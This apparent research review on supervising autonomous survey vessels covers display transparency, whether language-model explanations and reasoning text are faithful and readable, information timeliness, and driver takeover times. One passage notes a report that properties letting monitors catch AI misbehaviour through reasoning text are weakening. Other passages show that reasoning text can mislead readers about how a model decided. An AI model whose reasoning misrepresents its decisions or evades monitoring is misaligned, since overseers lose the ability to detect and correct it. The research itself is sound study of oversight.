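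The benefit to final decisions appeared only in the second phase, when the computer was wrong in four of the ten trials. Marking the charts did not significantly improve decisions in either phase, although people who marked them tended to report more mental demand and frustration. A modest benefit could have gone unnoticed because each group had only about 15 people and each person saw only four wrong recommendations.

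The two experiments may have had different results because they gave participants different kinds of information. The Mars participants received facts about the situation, which they could compare with the recommendation. The people pricing apartments received details of how the model calculated its answer, but the clue to its mistakes was already on the screen. If this explanation is right, a camera view of the trawler would help the vessel operator more than a list of route scores. But nobody has compared the two kinds of information in the same task, and the participants in both experiments were members of the public.

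A simpler display can also work as well as a complete one. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people predicted how a swarm of robots would move. One display showed the position and heading of every robot, while another summarised the swarm as an ellipse. People predicted most accurately with these two displays and less accurately with displays that showed only the leading robots, so the ellipse seems to have worked because it kept the information the task required.

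In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested letting operators choose how much the system shows them. More transparency made people more accurate, but letting them choose the level did not make them more accurate than a fixed setting did. Designers therefore need to set the default display just as carefully when operators can change it.

### Choosing what to show

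The evidence best supports giving the system's reason along with its action. This helped people judge plans for drones, and the nuclear crews rated their situation awareness higher when they heard why equipment had failed. The evidence is fairly strong when people approve a system's proposals and weaker when they supervise a running system, and most of it comes from people without expertise in the task.

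The operator should also be able to check the reason. "Giving way: safety score 0.82" gives the vessel operator nothing to compare with the scene, but "Giving way to boat, no fishing gear detected" names things the operator can look for. Without such detail, operators may assume that the planner has noticed more than it has. In informal trials for a driving study, *Design of Proactive Interaction for In-Vehicle Robots Based on Transparency* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2022) found that people who received only a suggestion about what to do next assumed that the information behind it was there too.

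There is less evidence for putting this information on the main display. The nuclear experiments were realistic and used qualified crews, but they did not compare the same information in two places. The main display is still a sensible default for the survey vessels, because the operator has to compare the planner's information with the positions of real boats. The chart could mark each object the planner has detected and draw the vessel's intended track. The operator could then see a trawler with no net marked behind it, without turning to another screen.

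The evidence for removing information that changes no decision is mostly indirect. The apartment experiments suggest that irrelevant detail can hide a mistake, and the swarm experiment suggests that a good summary can leave out detail with little loss. But those tasks are very different from supervising vessels, and an item that looks useless on an ordinary day may be the only sign of a rare failure. The rejected routes and their scores could probably be removed, or moved to a page the operator opens when needed. The list of detected objects has to stay, because it can show that the planner has missed the net.

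Before removing anything else, the company could test operators with and without the item, and include cases where the planner is wrong.

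## Whether explanations and reasoning text can be interpreted

An operator who is shown a system's reasons still has to draw the right conclusions from them. A language model can easily justify its answer afterwards in fluent English, and many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought or reasoning text. Both are easy to read, but an operator who reads them may still misunderstand how the model reached its answer or what it will do next.

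### Readable, faithful and predictive explanations

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes the plausibility, faithfulness and utility of explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable. It is faithful if it accurately represents the system's internal reasoning that produced the output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) takes this definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation has utility if it helps people achieve a goal, and an operator's goal is usually to predict what the system will do.

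An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose vessel 3 slows down because its planner mistakes glare on the water for an obstacle. A boat is passing at the time, well clear of the vessel.

| Explanation | Readable? | Faithful? | Helps prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slowing to give the boat room" | Yes | No, the glare was the cause | No, the operator expects the vessel to speed up when the boat has gone |
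| A log of every calculation in the planner | No | Yes | No, nobody could work through it in time |
| "Code 7", from a separate program that has found patterns in old logs | No | No, the program has no access to the planner's calculations | Yes, if the operator has learned that vessels stay slow for 20 minutes after a code 7 |

Operators would probably choose the first explanation if the company asked which they liked best. Code 7 would be more useful at sea, although it could stop working without warning after an update to the planner. An engineer repairing the planner would need the log.

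Before language models became common, *Too much, too little, or just right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) examined how an explanation's soundness (nothing but the truth) and completeness (the whole truth) affected people's mental models of a software agent. Completeness mattered more. Adding certain types of information improved people's mental models, and people thought the longer explanations were more worth the effort of reading. "Slowing for an object ahead" is sound, but it is incomplete if the operator doesn't know that the planner can mistake glare for an object. The experiments on apartment prices show that extra detail can also do harm, so the type of information matters as well as the amount.

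### Judging which step led to which

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning text influenced later ones. They gave 15 grade-school maths problems to two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, which solved them all. To find the actual influences, they used a method that removes one step at a time:

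1. Choose a sentence in the reasoning text as the target.
2. Delete one earlier sentence and keep everything else that comes before the target.
3. Have the model write the next sentence again.
4. Compare the new sentence with the target. If the meaning has changed, the deleted sentence influenced the target.

In symbols, sentence *c* influences target *t* if

*M*(*q*, all sentences before *t*) ≠ *M*(*q*, the same sentences without *c*)

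where *q* is the problem, *M* is the next sentence the model writes, and ≠ stands for a difference in meaning. Another language model rated how similar the two sentences were from 0 to 10. Levy and colleagues counted 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the cases in between. They checked 200 sentences by hand and agreed with the rating every time.

They then recruited 80 native English speakers with university degrees, who each answered 50 questions. Each question showed the maths problem, the reasoning text up to the target, and four marked sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants saw how the model's next sentence would begin without the influential one. High scorers earned a bonus.

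On average, participants answered 29 percent of the questions correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48 percent. People with a technical background or more experience of AI did no better, and neither did people who spent longer on a question. On half the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40 percent of the time.

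Participants were right 37.8 percent of the time with DeepSeek-R1's text and 20.9 percent with Qwen-3's, a large difference that the average hides. So they learned something from DeepSeek-R1's text, but the sentence that looked influential in Qwen-3's was often the wrong one. With only two models and 15 easy problems, it's hard to know which result is more typical.

### What step removal can and cannot show

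One problem in the test asked how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Of the four options, the right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that sentence the model began to write something else. Another option stated the length of the sprints and looks like the obvious source.

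Step removal shows that the deleted sentence affected what the model wrote next, but it does not rule out that the model used the sentence about sprint length. The original problem also gave the length, so it was still available to the model after the deletion. When two passages state the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, even if the model relies on the fact.

The method also measures changes in the next sentence, not in the final answer. Removing "let me break this down" may only have changed the order in which the model worked. An operator usually cares more about what would have changed the decision.

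Levy and colleagues made the models always choose the most likely next word, so that any change had to come from the deletion. This can make a small influence look large. Suppose a model has a 51 percent chance of starting its next sentence with "Each" and a 49 percent chance of starting it with "So", and a deletion reverses these chances. The model will now write a different sentence, although the deletion shifted the probabilities by only 2 percentage points. Models normally choose words with some randomness, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should account for this variation instead of relying on single runs. A tester could generate the next sentence 100 times with the earlier sentence and 100 times without it, then compare how often each continuation appears.

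According to Levy and colleagues, a reader must be able to identify these influences to understand the model's process from its text. This requirement is reasonable for an investigator who wants to know why a model reached a decision. But an operator can do useful work without meeting it, such as spotting a wrong figure without knowing which sentence led to it.

### Flawed text and right answers

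An answer can be correct even when its reasoning text is flawed. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that, in experiments with models trained on grade-school maths, 31.6 percent of the correct answers to the hardest problems came with invalid reasoning text. An operator who rejected every answer with flawed reasoning would discard nearly a third of the correct answers to such problems.

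The researchers also trained models on reasoning text with some of the words scrambled. These models were almost as accurate as those trained on clean text, although none of the reasoning they wrote passed an automatic check. The text can therefore help a model reach an answer without being a valid argument for it. The experiments did not test whether the text faithfully described the models' internal reasoning, which may be valid even when the text is not.

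One more direct test of faithfulness is to ask a model which words in a question determined its answer, delete those words and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the explanation was probably wrong, or the remaining words were enough by themselves. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) used checks of this kind and found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. A company therefore can't assume that explanations which passed a test on one task will be faithful on another.

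*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening. Monitors catch misbehaviour partly by reading the system's reasoning text.

### When explanations help people predict

An operator might misunderstand how a model reached its answer but still be able to predict from its explanation what it will do next. To measure whether explanations help people predict a system's behaviour, Hong and Roth followed a procedure from Hase and Bansal (2020). Hong and Roth's 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a second, first without its explanation and later with it.

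As the section on testing described, the explanations made people much more confident but barely more accurate. Part of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The change in accuracy depended on how the second question differed from the first.

| The second question | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
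| Replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Overturned an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Changed a quantity word | 82% | 84% |
| Was a free variation by a language model (average of three sets) | 53% | 53% |

Each set contained 100 questions, so the largest gain amounts to six more right predictions and could partly be luck.

Participants also wrote down how they made each prediction. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the second question. For example, one participant read that US lunch programmes provide free or cheaper meals to "eligible" students, and inferred that the model would answer as if few students were guaranteed a lunch. Explanations helped little when the two questions were nearly the same, because participants could predict the same answer again, or when the second question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered.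 One explanation depended on all conditions being met, and the participant couldn't tell what the model would answer once a condition changed.

Some explanations led people away from a correct prediction. In one example, the model had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and the participant concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. The comparison was persuasive but did not determine the model's next answer. Hong and Roth chose these cases as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often each kind occurs.

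For the survey vessels, "Slowing: object within 300 metres" gives the operator a criterion to apply to the next encounter, while "Slowing for safety" does not. A criterion can still mislead operators if it is false or has exceptions they don't know about.

### The case for models' explanations of themselves

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They had language models predict the behaviour of other models with and without those models' explanations of their own behaviour. Explanations from every model tested improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. By comparison, people's error rate in Hong and Roth's experiment fell from 38.6 to 36.6 percent, which is about one in 20 mistakes.

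This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different questions, but explanations may contain information about a model's behaviour that other models can use and people mostly can't. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the explanations carry valuable information about how the models decide. Better prediction supports this conclusion but doesn't by itself show that the explanations are faithful, because something like code 7 would also improve predictions.

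A more fluent explanation isn't necessarily more useful. In their other study, Hong and Roth used a method that changes parts of a passage to find which sentences most affect a model's answer. They presented the result either in a stiff template, beginning "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", or in a smoother version written by GPT-4o-mini. The template improved another model's exact predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, and the smoother version by only about 2. Some of the difference may be due to lost content, because the template quoted the evidence in full, while GPT-4o-mini had to fit everything into one concise sentence.

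### Raw text, summaries and pictures

Reasoning text can run to thousands of words, and people find it tiring to read. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users for *When the Chain Breaks*. The users complained that the text was too long and repetitive, and they had trouble connecting conclusions to their premises when the model corrected itself or jumped between ideas. They looked for errors by searching the web or relying on what they already knew.

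Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four versions of the reasoning behind answers to questions about a short set of facts. The first was DeepSeek-R1's raw text. GPT-4o-mini wrote the second, a summary of under 100 words, and the third, an explanation written after the answer. The fourth was a correct derivation assembled from the facts by a conventional program. Each version had its own group of 25 people, who each read and rated five examples.

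| Version | "I understood the reasoning" (out of 5, higher is better) | Mental demand (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.55 | 2.87 |
| Explanation after the answer | 4.27 | 2.92 |
| Derivation by a program | 4.56 | 2.31 |

People rated the raw text worst on every measure of interpretability and found it the most demanding and frustrating. But when Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models on each version, three of the four were most accurate when trained on the raw text. The best text for training a model may therefore be a poor choice to show people.

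These ratings measure what people find readable, not what they understand. Participants rated whether they could anticipate the conclusion, but never had to predict anything. They also rated "faithfulness" by judging whether the reasoning was free of gaps and agreed with the facts provided, but they could not know whether the reasoning matched the computation inside the model.

A summary can also omit the sentence that matters most. Suppose a language model plans the day's survey and writes, in the middle of two pages, that it assumes no boats will be trawling. A summary without that line would be easier to read, but the operator would not see the best reason to reject the plan. GPT-4o-mini had only DeepSeek-R1's text, so its summaries could not reveal anything about the computation that the text left out.

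A display can instead show a summary and let the reader open the full text. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested two such displays with 18 people. A language model divided DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and summarised each one. One display showed the phases as blocks that filled the screen, and the other placed them along a timeline. Each participant used both displays and the raw text, with a different problem each time.

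Participants described the model's strategy better with either display (median score 1.5 out of 2) than with the raw text (1.0). They also found the work less demanding with the displays, although the difference was statistically significant only for the blocks. Their estimates of how much of the text the model had used for checking were typically off by 0.3 percentage points with the displays and 14.6 with the raw text. This comparison was unfair because the displays showed the percentages.

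The displays did not help people judge whether the model's answer was correct. Seventeen of the 18 participants were right with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy to check, so there was almost no room for improvement. Participants finished no faster with the displays, yet 17 of the 18 preferred one of them to the raw text. Felder and colleagues do not claim that the text or their displays reflect the model's actual computation.

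People can also prefer reasoning formats that make errors harder to find. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people compare six formats of reasoning from GPT-5. They planted a single error in some of the texts and asked participants to find it. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but plain step-by-step text was better for finding errors. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning, and people trusted them and were less willing to check them. But the texts averaged only about four steps, so plain text might lose its advantage when the reasoning is several pages long.

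### Choosing and testing an explanation

A designer should first decide what the reader needs the explanation for. An engineer looking for a fault in the planner needs a faithful account of the cause. The vessel operator needs to predict the next manoeuvre and notice mistakes, so a good first draft is a short statement of the trigger and the expected result, such as "Slowing for object 80 metres ahead; will speed up when it is clear." The camera view should open beside this message so that the operator can see whether the object is only glare.

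The designer should also consider what operators might wrongly infer. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that one guards against a likely misreading of the other. On the vessel display, "fishing gear not checked" could appear beside "giving way to boat".

The company can then test the draft in a simulator:

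1. **Remove the stated cause.** If the explanation is "slowing for the boat", replay the encounter without the boat. If the vessel still slows, remove the glare instead. If it slows in both cases, either cause may be enough by itself, so remove both. Repeat each replay several times if the system's behaviour varies.
2. **Have operators predict.** Use the prediction test from the section on testing, and include cases where the stated reason seems to apply but the system will behave differently.
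3. **Have operators look for faults.** Mix faulty outputs with correct ones, and count both the faults they find and the correct outputs they reject.
4. **Check the system's own accuracy.** *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that asking a language model for an explanation can make its answers worse, so compare its performance with explanations on and off.

Suppose the company tests two formats for explaining survey plans. With format A, operators find 16 of 20 faulty plans but also reject 12 of 20 correct ones. With format B, they find 14 of the faulty plans and reject 3 of the correct ones. If 20 of the next 1,000 plans are faulty, operators using format A would find 16 of them and reject about 588 correct plans, while operators using format B would find 14 and reject about 147. Format A is worth choosing only if finding two more faulty plans justifies rejecting about 441 more correct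 ones.

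## Giving information in time

Even an accurate, clear message is useless if the vessel reaches the net before the operator reads the message. To prevent this, a designer has to know how old information is when it reaches the screen, how long it stays useful, and how long the operator needs to act on it.

### Age and usefulness

Perry, Signori and Boon (2004) separate currency from timeliness in *Exploring Information Superiority*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They measure currency as the time a system needs to produce and distribute information. They leave out timeliness, which depends on the situation, but note that the question of how fast is fast enough is about timeliness.

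Ballou, Wang and colleagues (1994), in *Modeling Information Manufacturing Systems to Determine Information Product Quality*, turned timeliness into a score between 0 and 1:

currency = delivery time − input time + age at input

timeliness = (max(1 − currency ÷ useful life, 0))ˢ

Useful life is how long the item stays valid for its purpose. Yesterday's closing share price is recent enough for a long-term investor, but a day trader may need a price from the last few seconds. The exponent *s* sets how quickly the score falls as the item ages.

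Suppose a vessel's position is 3 seconds old when it enters the company's system and reaches the operator's screen 17 seconds later. The position's currency is then 20 seconds. If a position is useful for 60 seconds, its timeliness is 1 − 20/60, or 0.67, when *s* is 1, and 0.44 when *s* is 2.

| Age of the position | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1 | *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
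| 20 seconds | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 40 seconds | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 60 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company can derive the useful life from the error it can tolerate. At 7 km/h a vessel covers about 117 metres in a minute, so a useful life of 60 seconds is reasonable if the operator needs to know its position to within 120 metres. If the vessel slows to 2 knots, it takes almost two minutes to cover 120 metres, and a 20-second-old position scores 0.83.

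Designers choose *s* by judgement, and Ballou and colleagues say they can substitute other formulas. A score of 0.67 is therefore useful for comparing two designs, but it doesn't mean the operator will make the right decision 67 percent of the time.

The score also keeps falling after the position arrives. If the radio link fails, a position that scored 0.67 on arrival will score zero 40 seconds later, even though the vessel's symbol on the chart will look the same. The display should therefore show the age of each position and clearly mark any position whose useful life is over.

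Many items on a display combine several inputs. Ballou and colleagues score such an item by taking a weighted average of its inputs' scores, which can hide an input that is too old. Suppose the display calculates the distance between vessel 3 and a trawler from a vessel position that is 5 seconds old and a trawler position that is 50 seconds old. With a useful life of 60 seconds, the two positions score 0.92 and 0.17. Their average is 0.54, but the distance may be badly wrong because the trawler has moved since its position was recorded. For avoiding collisions, the age of the oldest input is a safer guide than the average score.

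### How often to report

The age of a position also depends on how often the vessel reports it. If a vessel reports once a minute and each report takes 5 seconds to arrive, the position on the screen is between 5 and 65 seconds old, and 35 seconds old on average. Doubling the delay to 10 seconds raises the average to 40, which the operator would hardly notice. If the vessel reports every 10 seconds instead, doubling the delay from 5 to 10 seconds raises the average age by half, from 10 seconds to 15.

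In *Risk Management and Data Quality Selection*, Bansal and Kauffman (1991) came to a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of systems that forecast financial risk. In their model, delay does more harm when reports are frequent. They recommend correcting inaccurate data before paying for more frequent reports, which they predict will help only as far as the investor can respond to them. They didn't test these predictions on people, but the last one probably applies to the survey company too, since an operator who looks at each vessel every 12 seconds gains little from a new position every second.

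### A time budget for one alert

A designer can check whether an alert will arrive in time by adding up how long each step takes before the alert has an effect. Suppose the company fits vessel 3 with a detector for fishing gear. When the gear comes within range, a command can still keep the vessel clear for the next 120 seconds.

| Step | Time needed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The detector recognises the gear | 15 s | 15 s |
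| The alert travels to shore | 5 s | 20 s |
| The operator notices it | 20 s | 40 s |
| The operator understands the situation | 30 s | 70 s |
| The operator decides and acts | 25 s | 95 s |

The table shows that the operator has 25 seconds to spare. A camera view that opens with the alert might save 15 of the 30 seconds the operator needs to understand the alert, while a faster radio link could save at most 5 seconds.

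However, some alerts can still come too late when the average total time fits the budget. Suppose the 20 seconds for noticing is an average. Nine times in ten the operator notices in 10 seconds, but the tenth time they are busy with another vessel and take 110 seconds. The total then averages 95 seconds, but it is 85 seconds in nine cases and 185 in the tenth, so one alert in ten comes too late.

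The company should therefore test the whole sequence in a simulator, from the first sight of the gear to the command taking effect, and count the responses that take longer than 120 seconds. Adding up the slowest time for each step would be too pessimistic, because the steps are rarely all slow at once.

### Waiting for a more certain answer

The detector will make fewer mistakes if it watches longer before raising an alert. But waiting another 40 seconds for confirmation raises the total from 95 seconds to 135, and the operator acts 15 seconds too late.

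Ballou and Pazer call this balance the accuracy-timeliness tradeoff in *Designing Information Systems to Optimize the Accuracy-Timeliness Tradeoff*. Their example is an estimate of this month's economic activity, which becomes more accurate as data come in but less relevant to decisions as the economy changes. They found that a designer can often choose a good time to give the information with only a general idea of how quickly accuracy rises and relevance falls.

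For the fishing-gear detector, the company could estimate both from recorded encounters. Some encounters leave the operator more than 120 seconds and others less, so a longer wait makes a growing share of alerts late. Suppose the recordings give these results:

| Extra wait | Alerts that are right | Alerts that arrive in time | Right and in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 95% | 66.5% |
| 20 seconds | 85% | 90% | 76.5% |
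| 40 seconds | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, which assumes the detector is as accurate in short encounters as in long ones. A 20-second wait is best here. An engineer who looked only at accuracy would choose 40 seconds and make the alert nearly useless.

Ballou and colleagues also proposed a formula for what information is worth to its user:

value = full value × (*w* × qualityᵃ + (1 − *w*) × timelinessᵇ)

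Here *w* is the weight the user gives to quality, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how sensitive the user is to quality and timeliness. If *w* is 0.5, a perfectly accurate item keeps half its value even when its timeliness is zero. This makes sense for a monthly credit-card statement, which is still worth having a week late, but not for an alert about a net that the vessel has already hit. For alerts, a designer should multiply quality by timeliness, so that a score of zero for either makes the alert worthless.

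A two-stage alert can avoid part of the tradeoff. The detector sends "possible fishing gear, checking" as soon as it recognises something, then confirms or cancels the warning 40 seconds later. The first message reaches shore after 20 seconds, and the operator notices it at 40 seconds and starts looking at the chart. The confirmation arrives at 60 seconds, while the operator is still working out the situation, and they can still act by 95 seconds, as before.

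This works because the detector and the operator check at the same time. Perry and colleagues calculate the delay of such a system with the critical path method, in which the longest chain of steps sets the total time. In the two-stage alert, the confirmation arrives at 60 seconds and the operator is ready to decide at 70, so speeding up the confirmation would save no time. Helping the operator notice the first message 10 seconds sooner would save 10 seconds. Both chains would then take 60 seconds, and the company would have to shorten both to save more.

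However, operators will see more false warnings, and they may start to ignore the first stage and wait for the second. They would then have only 60 seconds to notice the confirmation, understand it and act, which takes 75 seconds. The company would have to test whether operators still respond to the first message after several weeks of cancelled warnings.

### RAND's chain from information to awareness

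Perry and colleagues tried to calculate how the quality of information affects situation awareness. In their model of a military headquarters, sensors observe enemy units, fusion centres combine the sensor reports into one picture, and a network distributes that picture to its users. At each stage, they score the information from 0 to 1 for completeness (freedom from gaps), correctness (agreement with the facts) and currency.

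| Stage | Completeness | Correctness | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | *c*₁ × (1 − e^(−*c*₂)), where *c*₁ is the share of units detected and *c*₂ the share of the area covered | e^(−*A*), where *A* is the error in the estimates | e^(−*t*) |
| Fusion | The chance that at least one centre identifies a unit, times the share the central facility can process | A weighted average of how closely reports agree and how many units match earlier tracks | e^(−*t*) |
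| Network | The chance that every user receives the picture | The chance that every user receives it without errors | e^(−*t*) |

In each currency formula, *t* is the time the stage takes. The model multiplies each dimension's scores across the stages, so a picture that loses a tenth of its completeness at each of three stages ends up with 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. For currency, this has the same effect as adding the delays.

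The last step converts information quality into awareness, which Perry and colleagues define as the share of the picture that a person grasps. One version uses an S-shaped curve:

awareness = e^*x* ÷ (1 + e^*x*), where *x* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × quality

The constant *β*₀ determines how little a person understands when the information is very poor. More capable people have a higher *β*₁, so their awareness rises faster as the information improves. In a team, *x* also increases with the time its members have worked together.

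Following information through each stage in this way is useful because it shows where the losses occur. The formulas are much less convincing. Perry and colleagues call them illustrative and describe the detailed versions in an appendix as "purely speculative".

The completeness formula gives perfect sensors, which detect every unit and cover the whole area, a score of only 1 × (1 − e^(−1)), or 0.63. In the main text, *c*₂ can rise above 1 when sensors cover the same area repeatedly, so covering everything three times would raise the score to 0.95. Perry and colleagues chose this form to penalise a system that detects many units by luck while covering only a small part of the area. But an operator who can already see every boat around vessel 3 doesn't have a more complete picture because a second radar also detects them.

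The completeness score for the network falls whenever another user joins. With one user who has a 98 percent chance of receiving the picture, the score is 0.98. With 20 such users it is 0.67, although the first user's chance is still 98 percent. The score may suit a commander who needs all units to act together, but it is a poor measure of what one operator knows.

The score from the currency formula depends on the unit of time. A delay of 20 seconds gives a score of about 0.000000002 if *t* is in seconds, 0.72 if it is in minutes and 0.99 if it is in hours. To fix this, a designer could divide the delay by a reference time, such as 60 seconds for a vessel's position. But choosing that reference time requires knowing what the information is for, so the score would then measure timeliness. Currency is easier to interpret as a delay in seconds.

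The link to awareness is the weakest part of the chain. Perry and colleagues drew two sets of curves for four imaginary commanders of different ability. When information quality is 0.4, the most capable commander grasps about 100 percent of the picture on one set and 85 percent on the other. The second most capable grasps 88 and 52 percent. Without data from real people, nobody can tell which set is closer to the truth.

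### An experiment that checked the chain

*Estimating Situational Awareness Parameters for Net Centric Warfare from Experiments* (Hiniker, 2005) compared the model with results from a simulated naval battle in the Persian Gulf. Three teams, each made up of a retired admiral or general and two ship captains, protected oil platforms from fast attack craft. In half the battles, everyone saw a shared picture that combined data from satellites and the ships. In the other half, each captain saw only what their own ship's sensors detected, the senior officer saw only the satellite picture, and they had to exchange information by voice.

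At three points in each battle, the officers marked on a map the ships and other platforms they considered important. Hiniker measured their awareness as the share of the truly important ones that they marked correctly. Awareness averaged 58 percent with the shared picture and 53 percent without it, so the fuller picture helped a little. The true difference probably lies between 1 and 9 percentage points.

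Awareness also rose by about 2.5 percentage points for every hour the teams worked together, which fits the model's assumption that teams improve with time. But each team fought the same two battles twice, so some of the gain may have come from knowing the scenario.

The model's curve overestimated awareness. Most of its predictions were above 60 percent, while 10 of the 12 measured averages were below that. A straight line fitted the results better, but the comparison favors the line because Hiniker fitted it to the data and chose the curve's values by hand. Hiniker also left out the constant *β*₀, which Perry and colleagues set at −5 in their worked example. Without it, the curve cannot fall below 50 percent, however poor the information is.

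The experiment tested completeness and teamwork but did not vary the age of the information, so it provides no support for the currency formula. The survey company would learn more by delaying the positions on a simulated display by 0, 20 or 60 seconds and using SAGAT to measure how much each delay reduces the operator's awareness.

### How long drivers need to take over

Researchers have measured people's response times most thoroughly in automated cars, where a driver may have to take control when the automation reaches its limits. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from a takeover request or the appearance of a hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

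Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, but averages in different experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers who had to brake at a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds in one study, while drivers with a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 in another. Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiments and found what makes takeovers faster or slower.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
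|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 s slower |
| A second takeover compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A request to take over compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual request | 1.41 s faster |

The results for closed eyes and the results for sounds and vibrations each come from five or fewer studies. The other results are supported by more evidence. The effect of practice is a good reason to let operators rehearse takeovers.

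Drivers who have more time use some of it to check their mirrors and assess the traffic before they act, so the first row doesn't mean that a longer time budget does harm. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that designers should not always aim for a fast takeover. They recommend longer-range sensors to give drivers enough time.

The average of 2.72 seconds is too short to use as a safety limit. Accidents are more likely to involve the slowest drivers than typical ones, and experiments tend to leave out people who never responded. The average also measures when drivers first acted, which may be well before they have the car under control.

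In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the vehicle. The slowest reaction took 5.55 seconds, but regaining control took up to 21.20 seconds, so a designer who measured only reaction time would have missed most of the variation.

*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* reports that drivers in more urgent situations reacted faster but took longer to complete the whole takeover, and that faster reactions went with more abrupt driving. The paper attributes this to drivers having too little time to take in the traffic around them. In the vessel example, an operator with 10 seconds left might immediately order a sharp turn and steer into a second boat.

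Some real cars give drivers very little time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations that made them drift out of their lanes. One issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Few drivers could respond to such a late request, so they would have to notice the drift themselves and could not safely look away from the road.

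### How early is too early

Late requests are dangerous, but very early ones can also cause problems, according to a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They conclude that results improve as the time budget grows beyond the time drivers need, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long.

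They propose setting the budget for each situation with a simple sum:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

In the studies that recommended a time budget, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6 seconds. Drivers therefore seem to need more time after their first action than before it. These figures are rough because the studies judged success differently. One relied on older drivers' preference for 45 seconds over 15, while others looked for takeovers that were both safe and quick. The best budget also depended on speed. One study found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

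People also differ in how well they take over. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the main predictor of whether drivers avoided a collision when they took over, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Designers can reduce the demands on working memory by keeping the important facts on the screen during a takeover, so that an operator who takes control of vessel 3, for example, doesn't have to remember where the trawler was.

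The survey company can't work out from the driving results how many seconds its operators need, because a driver is already sitting in the car and supervises only that car, while the operator ashore may be looking at another vessel. Its operators probably need a buffer too, and the vessel budget leaves only 25 seconds beyond the 75 that a response takes. The company could also show the time remaining, for example "Fishing gear ahead: act within 100 seconds", so that operators don't mistake an early alert for a false one or rush when they have time to check.

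### Explaining an action before or after it happens

The same time budget determines when an explanation can still affect a decision. Suppose the planner schedules a turn to port for vessel 3 and sends the explanation ashore. The message takes 5 seconds to arrive, and the operator needs 75 seconds to notice it, understand it and act. The planner therefore has to send the message at least 80 seconds before the turn to give the operator a real chance of stopping it.

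A warning 10 seconds before the turn is too late for that, but it may still prevent confusion, because an operator who happens to be looking will know the turn is deliberate. If a boat suddenly changes course and the planner has only a few seconds to avoid it, the planner should turn first and explain afterwards. The operator can use that explanation to correct their mental model and predict the next turn better.

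An early explanation may become outdated, because the planner can still change the plan. If the trawler speeds up during those 80 seconds, the planner may cancel the turn, leaving the operator expecting a manoeuvre that won't happen. The display then needs to clearly withdraw the earlier message instead of just adding a new one below it.

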